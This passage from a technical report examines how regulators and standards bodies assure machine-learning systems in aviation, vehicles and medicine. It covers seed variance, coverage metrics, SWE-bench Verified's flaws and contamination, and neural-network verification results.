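None of this is binding yet. EASA describes its 2024 guidance as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. It began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields such as air traffic management.

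EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, says organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records. EASA would initially limit how critical a learned system may be, and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. Retraining would be offline, and each new version would go through a documented change process. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes the stricter view that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or track how they reach their decisions. On that view, even complete learning assurance records would not be enough for most neural networks.

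In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The proposal would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards; symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge; and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still presented it as a proposal in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. That paper recommends considering the parts of the framework together "rather than as separate checklists" and does not suggest that other authorities copy the framework unchanged.

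The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE and SAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it as ED-324/ARP6983. SAE and EUROCAE's presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and gave a publication target of June 2026. An earlier version of the committee's web page had given the end of 2025. The standard did not appear in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records the same status on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE expects the accompanying use cases and supporting information by mid-2027.

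The title of ED-324 has also changed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the document a "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval", but the title now uses the phrase "Development and Assurance considerations". The new title no longer mentions a process standard or certification approval, though it may only be a better description of the contents.

According to the draft, the existing standards do not fit neural networks. Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace source code to functional requirements, but a network's detailed design comes from training, and developers cannot trace it directly to what the system is for. The committee therefore groups the models and the data processing they need into one "machine learning constituent". Developers apply the new objectives inside the constituent and the established standards outside it.

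The draft covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that takes place before the system enters service. It also excludes any function above assurance level C, where the worst effect of a failure is "major". The committee presents this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The time needed for testing is another reason for it. Aviation practice generally allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. By the 3/n rule, showing that a network meets the standard for major failures takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 units can complete in about four months. The standard for hazardous failures would take the same 100 units 34 years.

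The limit works only if the safety analysis classifies failures correctly. Boeing rated the unintended activation of MCAS as only "major", and a learned function with the same mistake in its safety analysis would have qualified for the new standard.

The draft also uses two ideas of success. The committee treats an installed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates the safety of a learned system with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. These views are consistent if "correct" means that the installed network calculates what the trained one did, but not if a pilot takes it to mean that the warning will be right.

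### Arguments from York and rules for road vehicles

The University of York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS) in 2021. It has six stages: setting the scope of the assurance, deriving safety requirements for the model, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. The stages resemble EASA's, but each one produces part of a safety case. AMLAS provides a template for the argument, and developers fill in the claims and evidence for their own system.

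At the data stage, for example, developers using the template claim that the data are good enough for the safety requirements, and they have to support that claim under the headings of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. If the engine maker has no readings from climbs on hot days, an assessor can see the gap in a data log. An AMLAS argument should also contain the maker's reason for accepting the gap, such as a fixed-temperature alarm that covers it. Common templates therefore make both records and reasoning easier to compare. They cannot ensure that the reasoning is sound, and using them requires the same scarce skills as writing safety cases for conventional software.

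In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262, which covers faults in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the system cannot cope with the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a life cycle for the AI component and another for its data, and calls for an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not specify what proportion of pedestrians a camera must detect. SAE's J3321, dated March 2026, is also for road vehicles.

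### Medical devices and planned changes

In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain agreed on ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices. Some would have been familiar to researchers on the Aston project, such as the principles that test data should be independent of training data and that the people in the data should represent the intended patients. The ten principles describe good practice in general terms and contain no measures or limits.

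Assessing a medical device from the beginning each time its manufacturer retrains the network would be slow and might discourage manufacturers from fixing known weaknesses. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application each time.

In the three parts of a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Suppose the maker of a sleep-scoring system like Questar wants to add recordings from a new type of EEG machine. The plan could specify 300 new patients from three clinics, how two specialists will score their recordings, and the network's lowest acceptable agreement with those specialists. If the retrained network fell below that figure, the manufacturer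 would not release it.

Unlike the 1997 guidelines, this arrangement sets a pass mark for a device before anyone has seen the result, so the manufacturer is not tempted to choose a limit that the finished network happens to meet. The mark applies only to that device, and another manufacturer may propose a different one. A good plan must also specify where fresh test data will come from, because successive versions cannot be tested fairly on the same 300 patients.

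### The EU AI Act and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies across industries. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control their data, keep records and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request.

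Once the Commission has published a reference to one of these standards in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Providers may choose another way to comply, but then have to show that it meets those requirements. An authority can still challenge a system that follows the standard.

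The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements partly because the standards were not ready. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act's requirements reach civil aviation separately, through aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards applying them.

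A presumption of conformity settles the legal question of who has to prove what. An assessor can learn from it how often a system will fail only as far as the standard's tests measure this. The Act does require providers to state a system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in its instructions, which gives buyers at least a figure to question.

### Who sets the pass mark

The table applies the distinction between activities, measures, pass marks and confidence to the main documents.

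| Document | Activities | Measures | Pass marks | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance (2024) | Fixed as objectives | Several suggested | Set by the applicant | Bound required, method open |
| NPA 2025-07 (proposed) | Fixed in general terms | Defined by the organisation | Left to the application | Not fixed |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Fixed, varying with severity | Derived from system requirements | Derived from system requirements | Not fixed; use capped at level C |
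| AMLAS | Fixed in six stages | Chosen for each system | Derived from safety requirements | Argued in each safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Fixed as a life cycle | Chosen for each system | Derived from safety requirements | Argued for each system |
| Good machine learning practice | Principles only | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| FDA change control plan | Fixed as parts of a plan | Proposed by the manufacturer | Proposed in advance, approved by the FDA | Judged for each device |
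| EU AI Act | Fixed in outline | Declared by the provider | "Appropriate" level | Presumption of legal conformity only |

None of these documents contains a general figure for how accurate a network must be, because the accuracy needed depends on the rest of the system as well as on the harm from an error. Suppose an engine overheats once in 10,000 hours, and the safety analysis allows the crew to miss an overheating only once in 10 million hours. If the network is the only warning, it may miss one overheating in 1,000. If a separate alarm also monitors the engine and fails once in 100 times, independently of the network, the network may miss one in ten. By the 3/n rule, the maker would have to test about 3,000 cases of overheating without a miss for the stricter limit, but only 30 for the looser one. A single limit for all networks would therefore be either unsafe for the first system or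 stricter than the second needs.

Both engines in this example meet the same target of one missed overheating in 10 million hours. Committees can therefore standardise the target for the whole system and let the safety analysis set the network's share. But the calculation holds only if the alarm and the network fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason not to assume that they do.

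As a result, a buyer learns little from the fact that a system passed. A buyer comparing two engine warning systems, both developed by the same method and both approved, cannot tell if one network misses a hundred times as many cases as the other. Regulators also find it harder to learn from experience, because they can infer little from one system's failure about the limits used in the next. A maker that chooses its own measure, data and limit can use each choice to make a mediocre network look satisfactory.

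There is some evidence that this happens with conventional software. Forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) compared five audits of such software with the relevant standard, ASB 018. All five could count as compliant, yet all fell short of the standard's goals. The researchers inferred those goals because the standards body had not stated them, so another reader might judge the audits less harshly. They traced the gaps to the standard's design and recommended working out its intended outcomes in detail to find where it needs to be more specific. They also advised involving others besides standards bodies and the users of standards, since users tend to want flexibility.

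## Why the same method can produce different networks

Suppose the engine maker trains its overheating network twice with the same data, settings and test set. It changes only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both networks pass the test with the same score. According to the third premise of the Aston argument, passing common checks is comparable evidence across projects. If that holds for separate projects, it should certainly hold for two training runs by one maker.

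### Fifty networks trained alike

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier design of the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Only the seed differed. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on altered versions of the same photographs, and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

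| Test images | Average accuracy (per cent) | Standard deviation between networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |

All 50 networks did far worse on pixelated images, and testing any one of them would have revealed this weakness. The differences between the networks are more troubling for the Aston premise. The networks were practically equal on ordinary images, but on pixelated ones the range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15 to 24 per cent. A network's score on ordinary images gave almost no indication of where it would fall in that range.

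D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification, and they illustrate it with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2. It is also 0.2 if β is 1.2 and D is 1. Both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but in the first epidemic about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5 per cent. The early data determine only the growth rate, so the starting point of the fitting program decides which pair it returns. A network with more weights than training examples leaves far more undetermined.

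D'Amour and colleagues also found this effect in a medical system. They trained ten networks to detect eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. The networks' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 images from that type of camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain the difference. The Aston assessors had raised a similar question about Questar, whose developers had not compared different EEG recorders.

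### Newer systems show the same effect

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition system built on a language model six times, each with a different seed. All six runs began from identical weights, so the seed could affect the result mainly by changing the order of the recordings. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on unseen recordings from the same source as the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. A developer who chose the version with the lowest error rate on the first test, as is usual, would have picked the one with the highest on Common Voice.

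The usual error bars don't capture this variation because they show how much a score might change with different test recordings, not with another training run. For Black speakers, the group the system served worst, the uncertainty interval for one run was 1.76 points wide, but scores across the six runs spanned 4.68 points.

The seed mattered less when the training data was more varied. With 460 hours of speech, the seed affected measures of fairness between groups more than a deliberate design change did in 23 of 30 comparisons, but that fell to six with 960 hours from a wider range of recordings. The study covered only English and one family of models, so the figures may not carry over to other systems.

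Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 points. Le and Cao then used software that tries to prove that no slight change to an image's pixels can alter the network's answer. The software succeeded for 54 per cent of images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 29 points. Le and Cao describe the work as preliminary, and the spread was smaller at the other sizes of change they tried. A failed proof does not show that a network is fragile, since the software had only five minutes for each attempt. Even so, two networks with the same accuracy could give an assessor very different amounts of evidence of robustness.

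### Recording the seed and repeating the training

Supporters of the Aston argument can fairly reply to these experiments that an assessor approves a particular set of weights, and if she has tested those weights, it does not matter what another seed would have produced. The argument's premise also holds quite well under familiar conditions, because networks produced by the same procedure are about equally accurate. But when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, two makers' networks could behave very differently even if their records were identical except for the seed.

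In principle, recording the seed makes a training run repeatable. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends separately recording the random states for the starting weights, the order of the data and any random steps during training, along with the software and hardware. A single general seed may not be enough, and results can differ between computers even with all these records. An assessor can use the records to confirm that the maker trained the network as it claimed, but an exact repeat of the run also reproduces the network's weaknesses.

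Training several networks shows how much their behaviour varies. If a serious weakness appears in a proportion q of training runs, the chance that at least one of m runs has it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If a weakness affects one training run in ten, six runs give a 47 per cent chance of seeing it, and a 95 per cent chance takes 29 runs. Training 29 times is easy for a small engine network but takes a lot of computing for a large model. The maker must also test the networks under changed conditions, because the six speech systems looked the same on familiar recordings.

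A maker with several networks will want to release the best one. Le and Cao object that this turns the seed into another setting tuned on the test data. They split their test images in two and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. This held for handwritten digits, but the link was weak for photographs of frost on Mars. A maker that selects a network this way therefore needs fresh data to measure the network's performance, as Paven required after any change that test results had influenced. *The Impact of Stochasticity* also suggests combining several networks by majority vote or averaging, which makes the result depend less on one seed but does not remove the errors the networks share.

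Tests under changed conditions address the problem most directly, and D'Amour and colleagues recommend them for any behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. A standard could require every maker of medical imaging systems to leave images from one type of camera out of training and report the network's results on them. But these tests cover only the changes that somebody thought of in advance. Among the 50 image classifiers, a good score under one kind of alteration did not reliably predict a good score under another, so a network that passes a test on blurred images may still do unusually badly on pixelated ones.

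### Requirements known mainly through examples

A sensor can supply the correct value for an exhaust temperature, but many learned systems have to recognise things that people cannot define exactly. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on driverless cars which concluded that rules can only partly specify "pedestrian" and that examples must supply the rest. A rule such as "a person on foot" does not settle whether to include a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair, so the people who label the training images decide. If two suppliers each report detecting 99 per cent of pedestrians, their labellers may have counted different people as pedestrians.

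A partial specification reduces this difference. For example, it could require a car to detect anyone over one metre tall, standing or seated, within 40 metres in daylight. An assessor can test that requirement the same way for every supplier. Cases that the requirement does not cover still depend on the labels, and labellers may disagree about unusual cases even when they have the same written instructions.

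Developers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. In a conventional overheating alarm, an engineer can point to the line of code that handles a failed sensor. A network has no separate group of weights for this, because most weights affect many predictions. Developers can still link each requirement to the training examples that illustrate it and the tests that check it. An assessor could then see if the data contained no failed sensors.

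There is no similar substitute for tracing code back to requirements to find functions that nobody asked for. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. No requirement mentioned ink, and in conventional software a reviewer would probably have noticed code for detecting it and asked why it was there. In a network, somebody has to suspect the shortcut and test for it, for instance by comparing the network's results on pictures of the same lesion with and without marks.

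Much of conventional practice can, in principle, be transferred to neural networks. Radlak and colleagues cite an analysis of the techniques that the car standard ISO 26262 highly recommends for individual software units. About 70 per cent were applicable to learned components, directly or after adaptation. But the analysis did not examine how well they would find the new kinds of fault, and code coverage shows that an applicable technique can be very poor at finding them.

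### Counting neurons instead of lines of code

Structural coverage is a pass mark in DO-178C, but almost any test of a neural network achieves it. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and executed every line of code each time. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's nodes, or neurons, that respond strongly to at least one test input:

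neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input / all neurons

The outputs are scaled to between 0 and 1, and t is a threshold in that range. With t at 0.75, the same ten inputs never covered more than 34 per cent of the neurons, so it seemed the measure could distinguish thorough from superficial testing.

Later results were less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that 25 random inputs can be enough for nearly complete neuron coverage, and that unusual inputs can still cause faults once that coverage is reached. This probably differs from the earlier result because the networks and thresholds were different. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which coverage falls from 67 per cent to 17 per cent when the threshold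 is raised from 0 to 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also examined whether higher neuron coverage helps testers find defects. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks and made 64 comparisons. Only two comparisons showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative correlation. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic. All the defects were errors provoked by deliberately altered images, so coverage might work better for ordinary faults. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of testing, though they do not call it useless.

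Other researchers have tried to design better measures. A leading one, NLC, is based on how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show why NLC would work badly as a pass mark. Suppose two tests produce outputs of 10 and −10 from one neuron. The variance is 100. Adding two tests that produce 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so more testing lowers the score. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so a standard could not require complete coverage.

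In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on language models. The measures usually rose when the test inputs became more varied, as they should. But inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32 per cent more than inputs with random noise. An assessor could reasonably treat low coverage as a warning that a test set is too uniform, but she could not infer from high coverage that few faults remain. She also could not compare two makers' figures unless both had used the same measure and settings.

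### Data that do not match the conditions of use

If counting neurons does not show that testing is thorough, an assessor can ask whether the data include all the conditions that matter. EASA's MLEAP project found that there is no settled test for this. Radlak and colleagues cite a project that identified 1,470 separate hazards for computer vision, of the kind that glare or a dirty lens might cause. To show that a network fails on no more than 1 per cent of images with a given hazard, a maker needs about 300 independent images without a failure, or 441,000 for the whole list. Hazards can also occur together, and testing the more than one million possible pairs would take over 300 million images.

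A narrower operating domain makes this manageable. A maker that excludes night driving and snow can remove many hazards and most of their combinations. But the car must then reliably recognise when it has left the domain and respond safely. Results from makers that exclude different conditions will also be hard to compare.

Even a test set that matches the conditions of use can become outdated. A shipowner may switch to a new fuel blend, or the engine's injectors may wear, so that the same readings precede a different temperature. This changes the network's error rate even though the network itself is the same. Monitoring the network in use can reveal the change, and the maker can then retrain it on newer data.

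Retraining creates a new network, which needs its own tests. Two networks that are each 98 per cent accurate may err on entirely different cases, and would then disagree on 4 per cent of all cases. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, pairs of image classifiers disagreed on 16 per cent of ordinary photographs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that industry calls such differences between successive models "churn", and that they can disrupt other systems built around the earlier model even when accuracy has not improved. On the ship, engineers may have set a second alarm to catch the cases that the first network tended to miss, but after retraining, the network and the alarm could both miss the same cases.

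The maker should therefore compare the old and new networks' predictions case by case and repeat the tests of the whole system. Disagreement between models also matters when a prediction concerns a person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes checking whether a model retrained with different settings and data would give the same person a different result. A company that screens job applicants could use this check to find rejections that depend on an arbitrary choice in training. Models that agree could still be wrong, because they may all have learned from the same biased decisions.

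### How a shared test set loses its value

A committee could remove many of these differences by giving every maker the same test. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for language models, served this purpose for a time. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company created the set and why it stopped using it.

Each problem comes from a real fault report in one of 12 public software projects. The model has to correct the code, and its answer passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. OpenAI knew some tests in an earlier collection were unfair, so it had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Developers widely reported their scores on the set after its release in August 2024. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent, and OpenAI investigated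 why progress had slowed.

OpenAI selected 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in at least 59.4 per cent, or about 82 problems. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the problem had not asked for. The percentage does not apply to all 500 problems, because OpenAI chose difficult ones. But if an honest solver could pass none of those 82, the highest fair score on the full set would be about 84 per cent.

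OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training. The three models it tested, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the model's recorded reasoning included information about a later version of the software, which helped it guess what the hidden test required. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming or more exposure to the answers.

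OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure these models, but its own model was among those exposed. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also labels the set "Flawed".

Publishing the answers had removed the independence that a test score depends on. An organisation can keep its test problems secret and replace them regularly, but makers then have to trust questions they cannot inspect, and scores from different years are no longer directly comparable. Secrecy would also not have corrected the unfair tests, which three reviewers per problem had missed. A committee that makes a shared test part of a standard therefore also needs a way to correct it.

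### What can be standardised for general-purpose language models

People use the same language model to write letters, correct code and ask about their health. It has no single intended function or operating domain, so nobody can state in general what a pass should mean. SWE-bench Verified shows how difficult it can be to define a pass even for one fairly precise task.

A standard can still specify how to run a test. It could require developers to report the exact version of the model, the instructions and tools it received, and whether the test questions were in its training data. It should also fix the number of attempts, because a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A model with a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Without a common rule, one developer could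 report 30 per cent and another 83 per cent for equally good models.

Assessors can set a pass mark only for a specific use. For example, a shipping company that wants a model to summarise maintenance logs can define which omissions matter, collect typical logs and set a limit on errors. An assessor can then treat the model, its instructions and the surrounding software as the learned system, and examine it in much the same way as the engine network.

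A company that trains the general model further cannot assume that the general model's test results still apply. Ginjala and colleagues obtained their six different speech systems from the same starting point. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in BERT, an early language model. They trained it from the beginning five times, then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the adapted models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test, but the correlation between how strongly a model associated occupations with women and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A standard could require a new test after each adaptation.

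A model needs a separate assessment for each use, even if nobody retrains it. If the shipping company also uses its log-summarising model to advise the crew during an engine alarm, the company has to define what counts as an error in that use, collect new test cases and set a much stricter error limit.

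## What can be proved about a trained network

In 1997 Nabney and colleagues considered it generally impractical to prove either a neural network application or conventional software correct. It is still generally impractical for whole applications, but researchers can now prove narrower properties of networks far larger than Questar's, often within minutes.

### Properties that hold for every input

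A provable property usually has this form, where f is the network, X is a region of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

For the marine engine network, X could be every combination of readings in the operating domain, and Y could be all temperatures from 0 to 700 °C. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, the property is false, which anyone can confirm by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

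The network's main requirement, to predict the temperature to within 10 °C in 99 cases out of 100, does not fit this form. The correct answer depends on what the engine does in the next ten minutes, and no formula derives that from the readings. Whether the network meets the requirement also depends on how often each situation occurs, so engineers still have to test its accuracy.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, illustrate their method on a network with one input and two hidden nodes. Each hidden node is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The equations are:

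h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The output y is the absolute value of x, so if x lies between −1 and 1, y never exceeds 1. Suppose an assessor wants proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bounds, computes the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to settle whether y can exceed 1.5, because it allows both nodes to reach 1 at the same time, although h₁ does so only when x is 1 and h₂ only when x is −1.

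Splitting the problem into two cases solves it. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

A better approximation can avoid the split. Between −1 and 1, each node's value stays on or below a straight line:

h₁ ≤ (1 + x)/2

h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. Unlike intervals, the lines record that both nodes depend on the same input.

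### Why larger networks take longer

A network with n ReLU nodes can have up to 2ⁿ cases, because each node either passes its value on or outputs zero. With 300 nodes, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Each case is easy to solve because the network is linear within it, but nobody could work through them all. Katz and colleagues showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every such problem as networks grow.

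Their program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear problems, by allowing a node's value to be temporarily inconsistent with its input. The program repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a node into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10 per cent of the nodes was often enough to determine the state of all the others. Given enough time, an exact method like this either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

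The best current tools use branch and bound. They first calculate approximate bounds for the whole region, such as the straight lines above. If these bounds do not settle the question, the tool divides the region, or splits one node into its two cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each part, then splits only the parts still undecided. The approximation is sound, meaning it never excludes an output that the network can produce, though it may be too loose to give an answer.

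Larger networks usually have more undecided nodes, meaning nodes that could take either state, and each one can double the work. The bounds also become looser from layer to layer, since each layer starts from the previous layer's approximate ranges. A larger input region also leaves more nodes undecided.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that was a concern for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six hidden layers. It uses five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, to score five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, and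 a weak or strong turn left or right.

Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad advice in situations between the simulated ones. Existing tools for proving properties could handle only very small networks, such as those with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the networks.

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
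|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never ranks as the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| Six properties of single networks, such as advising a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left | 1 for each | 4 proved, 1 false, 1 no answer |

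Reluplex checked 171 combinations of property and network. It proved the property in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and timed out on five. The checks that finished took about ten days of computing.

The 35 networks that failed one property were not all corrected. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away, and the researchers report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The proof attempt thus contributed to validation by revealing a doubtful requirement. But an assessor should ask who decided to accept the behaviour, and why, because it is tempting to relax a requirement after a system has failed it.

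### Results from the 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers since 2020 in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

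Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property in the table above. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since most of the 2026 tools used graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once.

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from one set about classifying sentences, which used networks of only about 4,000 parameters, and the winner solved every problem in that set. Its results on other sets varied widely.

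| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The vision transformers were much harder to verify than VGG-16, although they have fewer than a thousandth as many parameters. They use more complicated functions than ReLU, and the team that proposed the set had removed the easiest problems. Some of the VGG-16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which keeps the input region very small. It would therefore be misleading to say that verifiers can now handle networks with 138 million parameters unless one also states the property being verified.

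Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can lower its accuracy. One classifier of small photographs, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value, classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's answer was right, and that no change within this limit would alter it, for 66.0 per cent of the images. A network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 was right on only 57.2 per cent, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds on about 5 per cent of 60,000 problems.

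Verifiers also give incorrect answers. The organisers award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one result counted as incorrect, although the count also includes answers with a missing counterexample. Agate had 955, and its developer reports that a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and the winner one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

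A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers can run the network on the counterexample. If nobody finds a counterexample, the organisers accept the proof. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The proofs may be right, but the proposers had removed most of the images for which they could find counterexamples, so the set was poorly suited to exposing false proofs. The organisers also include problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs.

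### What a proof leaves out

Most of the image problems concern local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer. A proof covers that image and a tiny region around it. The next photograph from the same camera will almost certainly fall outside the region, even if it shows the same scene. The ACAS Xu properties cover much more because five numbers describe each encounter, and engineers can define a range of encounters by setting limits on those numbers.

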